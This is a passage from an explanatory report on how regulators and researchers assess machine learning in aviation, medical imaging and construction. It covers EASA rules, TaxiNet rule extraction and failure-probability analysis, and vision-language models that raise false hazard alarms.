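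EASA's strictest limit on machine learning depends on how serious a failure would be. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept no machine learning at grades A and B, and accepts networks trained without labelled data only at grade D. No analysis of a network's internals, however good, currently exempts a developer from these limits.

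### Rules still in draft

The concept paper is not binding, although EASA can apply parts of it to a particular certification project. EASA is also developing binding rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications address explainability, technical robustness and human oversight, and a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but EASA did not include it in the list of recent work it presented that September.

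In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which now also covers Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period closed on 12 August.

For the September conference, EASA (2026) also suggested questions that other authorities could ask developers. They cover training data, performance, robustness, the human role and monitoring in service, but not how a network computes its output. EASA also proposed requiring developers to qualify an AI-based tool if a safety-related activity relies on its output without independent checks, much as DO-178C already requires for conventional tools.

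### The joint industry standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the main industry standard, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. Developers may use the standard only up to grade C. It leaves out human factors, which a separate subgroup is studying.

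The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

The committee calls its approach performance-based. Its published outline focuses on requirements, data, training and verification, and does not require an analysis of the network's internals. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, this emphasis on process worries the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA wants more evidence about the trained network itself, but the properties it has described, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, can all be measured without interpreting the network's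 internals.

The FAA has agreed on a way to certify one neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Its maker, Collins Aerospace, chose a function at grade D, where the pilot always makes the decision. The company submitted a description of the network and its intended use, details of the training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no analysis of the network's internals.

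However, they name rule extraction as a possible technique for EASA's explainability objectives. Researchers have tried it on a network whose task is close to that of a real aviation product.

### Extracting rules from TaxiNet's neurons

TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from images taken by a camera on the right wing. A hand-written controller uses the estimate to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the system should always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

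*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) explains how to extract rules about concepts that people have named, using handwritten digits as an example. The researchers run labelled images through a network, record the activity of each neuron, and note whether each image contains a feature such as a straight line. They then train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the neurons' activity, to predict whether the feature is present. One path through the tree gives the rule

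(neuron 31 ≤ 4.32 and neuron 45 ≤ 1.94) → the image shows the digit 1.

For TaxiNet, the features include the centre line, shadows and skid marks. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, tested how well such rules work on new images. The rule for "centre line present" found every image with a centre line and was right 93% of the time. The rule for "centre line absent" was always right when it applied, but found only 12% of the images without a centre line. A runtime monitor based on that rule would have raised no false alarms in the test, but would have missed 88% of the cases it was meant to catch. The rule for an aircraft positioned on the centre line was right only 13.5% of the time.

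As with concept analysis, even an accurate rule does not show that the network uses the centre line to estimate its position.

*Prophecy* (2025) applies a rule-extraction tool to a much simpler aviation network, which advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has 300 hidden neurons and receives seven numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A rule about it can be a precise mathematical statement about those numbers, and a solver might be able to prove that statement. TaxiNet receives images, so a rule about the centre line depends on people labelling centre lines correctly.

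### From misread images to a system-level probability

Păsăreanu, Gopinath, Mangal and colleagues went beyond individual rules in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and compared its estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading, using five zones across the runway for position and three directions for heading. The estimates matched the true zone in 62.4% of images and the true heading in 70.0%.

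A single misreading may do no harm, because the next image gives the controller another chance. To calculate the risk for the whole system, the team replaced the camera and network with these error rates. If s is the aircraft's true state and o is the network's reading, the probability of moving to a new state s′ is

The probability that the aircraft moves from state s to state s′, P(s → s′), is the sum of P(o | s) over every reading o that makes the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′.

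Repeating this step gives the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. The calculation requires the error rates, the controller's rules and a model of how the aircraft moves, but not an explanation of how the network works.

The results for one of the outermost zones show how much the assumption of independent errors matters. When the aircraft was in that zone, the network placed it correctly in 25.4% of images, in the next zone inwards in 36.4% and in the centre in 38.2%. Suppose the controller steers back unless it receives a centre reading, and the aircraft leaves the runway after five centre readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of leaving the runway is 0.382⁵, or about 0.8%. But successive images look much alike, so the network may repeat its first error. If it always repeated that error, the probability would be about 38%, nearly 50 times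 as high.

Another weak point is errors that never occurred in the test. For the same zone, the network did not report the opposite side of the runway for any of the 398 images, so the estimated probability of that error is zero. But the true rate could be as high as 0.75% by the failure-free formula.

The test images must also match the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports separate error rates for bright and dark scenes. In its published extract, which covers four combinations of position and heading, TaxiNet was right about 91% of the time in bright scenes and 39% in dark ones. A risk estimate based mostly on bright images would be far too low for an aircraft taxiing at dusk.

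The same paper offers a way to combine such conditions. The researchers choose a limit ε on the probability of failure in any one stretch of taxiing. They then use a solver to check that if an aircraft meets this limit and completes one stretch safely, it will also meet the limit at the start of the next. If the check fails, they try a larger ε. If it succeeds, the probability of failure over n stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 20 stretches with ε at 0.1%, this bound is about 2%.

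### Where TaxiNet's internals enter the calculation

Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from neurons in the network's later layers and used those rules in a runtime guard to decide which readings to trust. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images and rejected the other 18%.

In the outermost zone described above, the published counts imply that the guard rejected 68 images, 67 of which the network had misread. Almost all the rejections were correct, but the guard caught only 67 of the network's 297 errors. The network's accuracy was 25.4% on all the images and 30.3% on those the guard accepted. The aircraft also needs a safe way to respond to a rejection. It could take another image, but if it stopped each time, it would stop on more than one image in six.

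This is the nearest case to a chain from internal analysis to a safety figure. The table lists what each link depends on.

| Link in the chain | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| How often the network misreads each position | Counts on 11,108 labelled test images |
| Which readings the guard rejects | Rules about internal activity, extracted with the help of labelled images |
| How often the network misreads accepted images | Counts on the 9,125 test images that passed |
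| How a reading changes the aircraft's position | A model of the controller and the aircraft |
| How errors combine over time | An assumption about whether one error makes the next more likely |

Only the guard depends on the network's internals, and the benefit credited to it is calculated from test data. The argument is easier to accept because an assessor can check the error rates without believing any interpretation of the neurons. However, the internal analysis gives no reason to trust the figure on a runway that the test images do not represent. An assessor should ask for the same calculation with a guard that uses only the network's outputs, since Advani and colleagues found that output monitors predicted large driving errors at least as well as internal ones.

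### Image-reading software in medicine

Makers of software that reads medical images have an advantage over carmakers because they can count serious errors in a trial of manageable size. Suppose researchers test a program on 100,000 screening scans, 500 of which show a cancer. If the program detects 450 of those 500, its detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A carmaker would need billions of miles of driving to measure its rate of fatal failures as precisely.

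Device regulators rely mainly on this type of evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation on medical image analyzers, which mark suspicious areas for a doctor, requires makers to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. Makers must also test the software on its own and test whether doctors read images better with it. The regulation does not require them to explain what a trained network responds to.

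Regulators who ask for transparency mostly want information for users. In June 2024, the Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint guiding principles on machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, makers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" allow for a device whose logic nobody can explain. In the European Union, makers must provide a clinical evaluation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds that high-risk systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This provision, from the part of the Act that underlies EASA's proposal, does not require an analysis of internals either.

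Clinical performance therefore outweighs explanation, which is sensible as long as the patients in the trial resemble those the software will serve. The National Academies report that systems are often trained on images from a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Error rates can rise because cases that were rare in training become common. Testing at several kinds of hospital would reveal this more directly than examining the network.

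A large trial can still miss a failure in a small group. If 10 of the 500 cancers were in images with a pen mark, and the program missed all 10 because of the mark, its detection rate would fall by only two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Internal analysis could identify the group, as the melanoma audit did with plasters and reddened skin. Researchers could then collect more images from that group and measure the program's error rate on them.

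### False alarms on construction sites

In construction, a researcher used internal analysis to diagnose a known fault. In the United States, 1,034 construction workers died in 2024, 39% of them in transport and contact incidents, which include being struck by a vehicle or machine. Developers have begun using vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, to spot workers in danger. These models raise so many false alarms that people may start to ignore the alarms.

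Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, considered three possible causes of error. A model might fail to recognise the worker or the excavator. It might recognise both but not register how far apart they are. Or it might register the distance but still answer "hazard" because it has learned to associate workers and excavators with danger. Each cause would need a different repair, and an accuracy score does not show which one is responsible.

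Zhou edited photographs of building sites to make 355 pairs of scenes. Both images in a pair show the same worker and excavator, but the worker stands close to the machine in one and well clear of it in the other. A third version has no worker. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to answer "hazard" or "safe". The table gives how often each model answered "hazard" and its average score, where a positive number favours "hazard".

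| Scene | Qwen's score | Qwen answers "hazard" | InternVL's score | InternVL answers "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.8 | 11% | 4.8 | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator | 0.7 | 76% | 8.0 | 100% |
| Worker close to the excavator | 1.3 | 85% | 9.1 | 100% |

Adding a worker far from the machine raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker into danger did. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2. In the quarter of far scenes where the worker was farthest from the machine, Qwen still answered "hazard" 66% of the time.

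These results came from changing the images and reading the models' answers. Zhou also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to test whether it encoded distance. The classifier trained on Qwen's activity ranked a near scene above a far one 82% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen's own answer score. The figures for InternVL were 91% and 63%. Zhou always tested the classifiers on pairs not used in training, so they could not succeed by memorizing a scene.

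On the edited images, both models had more information about distance than they used. This finding was the main contribution of the internal analysis because it suggested that sharper images or better object recognition would not solve the problem.

The best single feature for distance in a sparse autoencoder ranked near and far scenes correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The information was spread across many features, so an analyst who looked for a single one might have wrongly concluded that Qwen did not represent distance at all.

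The diagnosis is much less certain for unedited photographs. Zhou tested Qwen on 140 of them, all containing a worker and an excavator and half showing a real violation. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes. The classifier that had read distance from Qwen's activity scored 52% on these photographs, little better than chance. Qwen may represent distance differently in unedited photographs, or may not capture it well enough.

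### Whether the diagnosis led to a fix

Zhou tried to remove the fault by switching off individual neurons and groups of attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input. No component was found to be responsible. With one group of heads switched off, the model cleared 15 percentage points more of the safe scenes but missed 10 points more of the dangerous ones. Raising the score needed for a warning would have had the same effect.

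One correction partly worked for Qwen. Zhou pushed the model's activity towards "safe" only when the distance classifier indicated that the worker was far away. This raised the share of safe scenes that Qwen cleared from 22% to 58%, but lowered the share of dangerous scenes it detected from 86% to 78%, which would be a serious loss for a system meant to protect workers. Adjusting the warning threshold to give the same detection rate would have cleared only 36% of the safe scenes. A gentler correction lowered detection by only about one percentage point but cleared just 30% of the safe scenes. None of the corrections changed InternVL's answers.

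The correction is not ready for a building site, because it depends on a classifier that failed on unedited photographs. Zhou suggests retraining the models on both safe and dangerous scenes of workers and machines together, or adding a separate component that measures the distance between them. Zhou tested neither, but engineers could judge both by counting missed hazards and false alarms on new photographs, without examining the network again.
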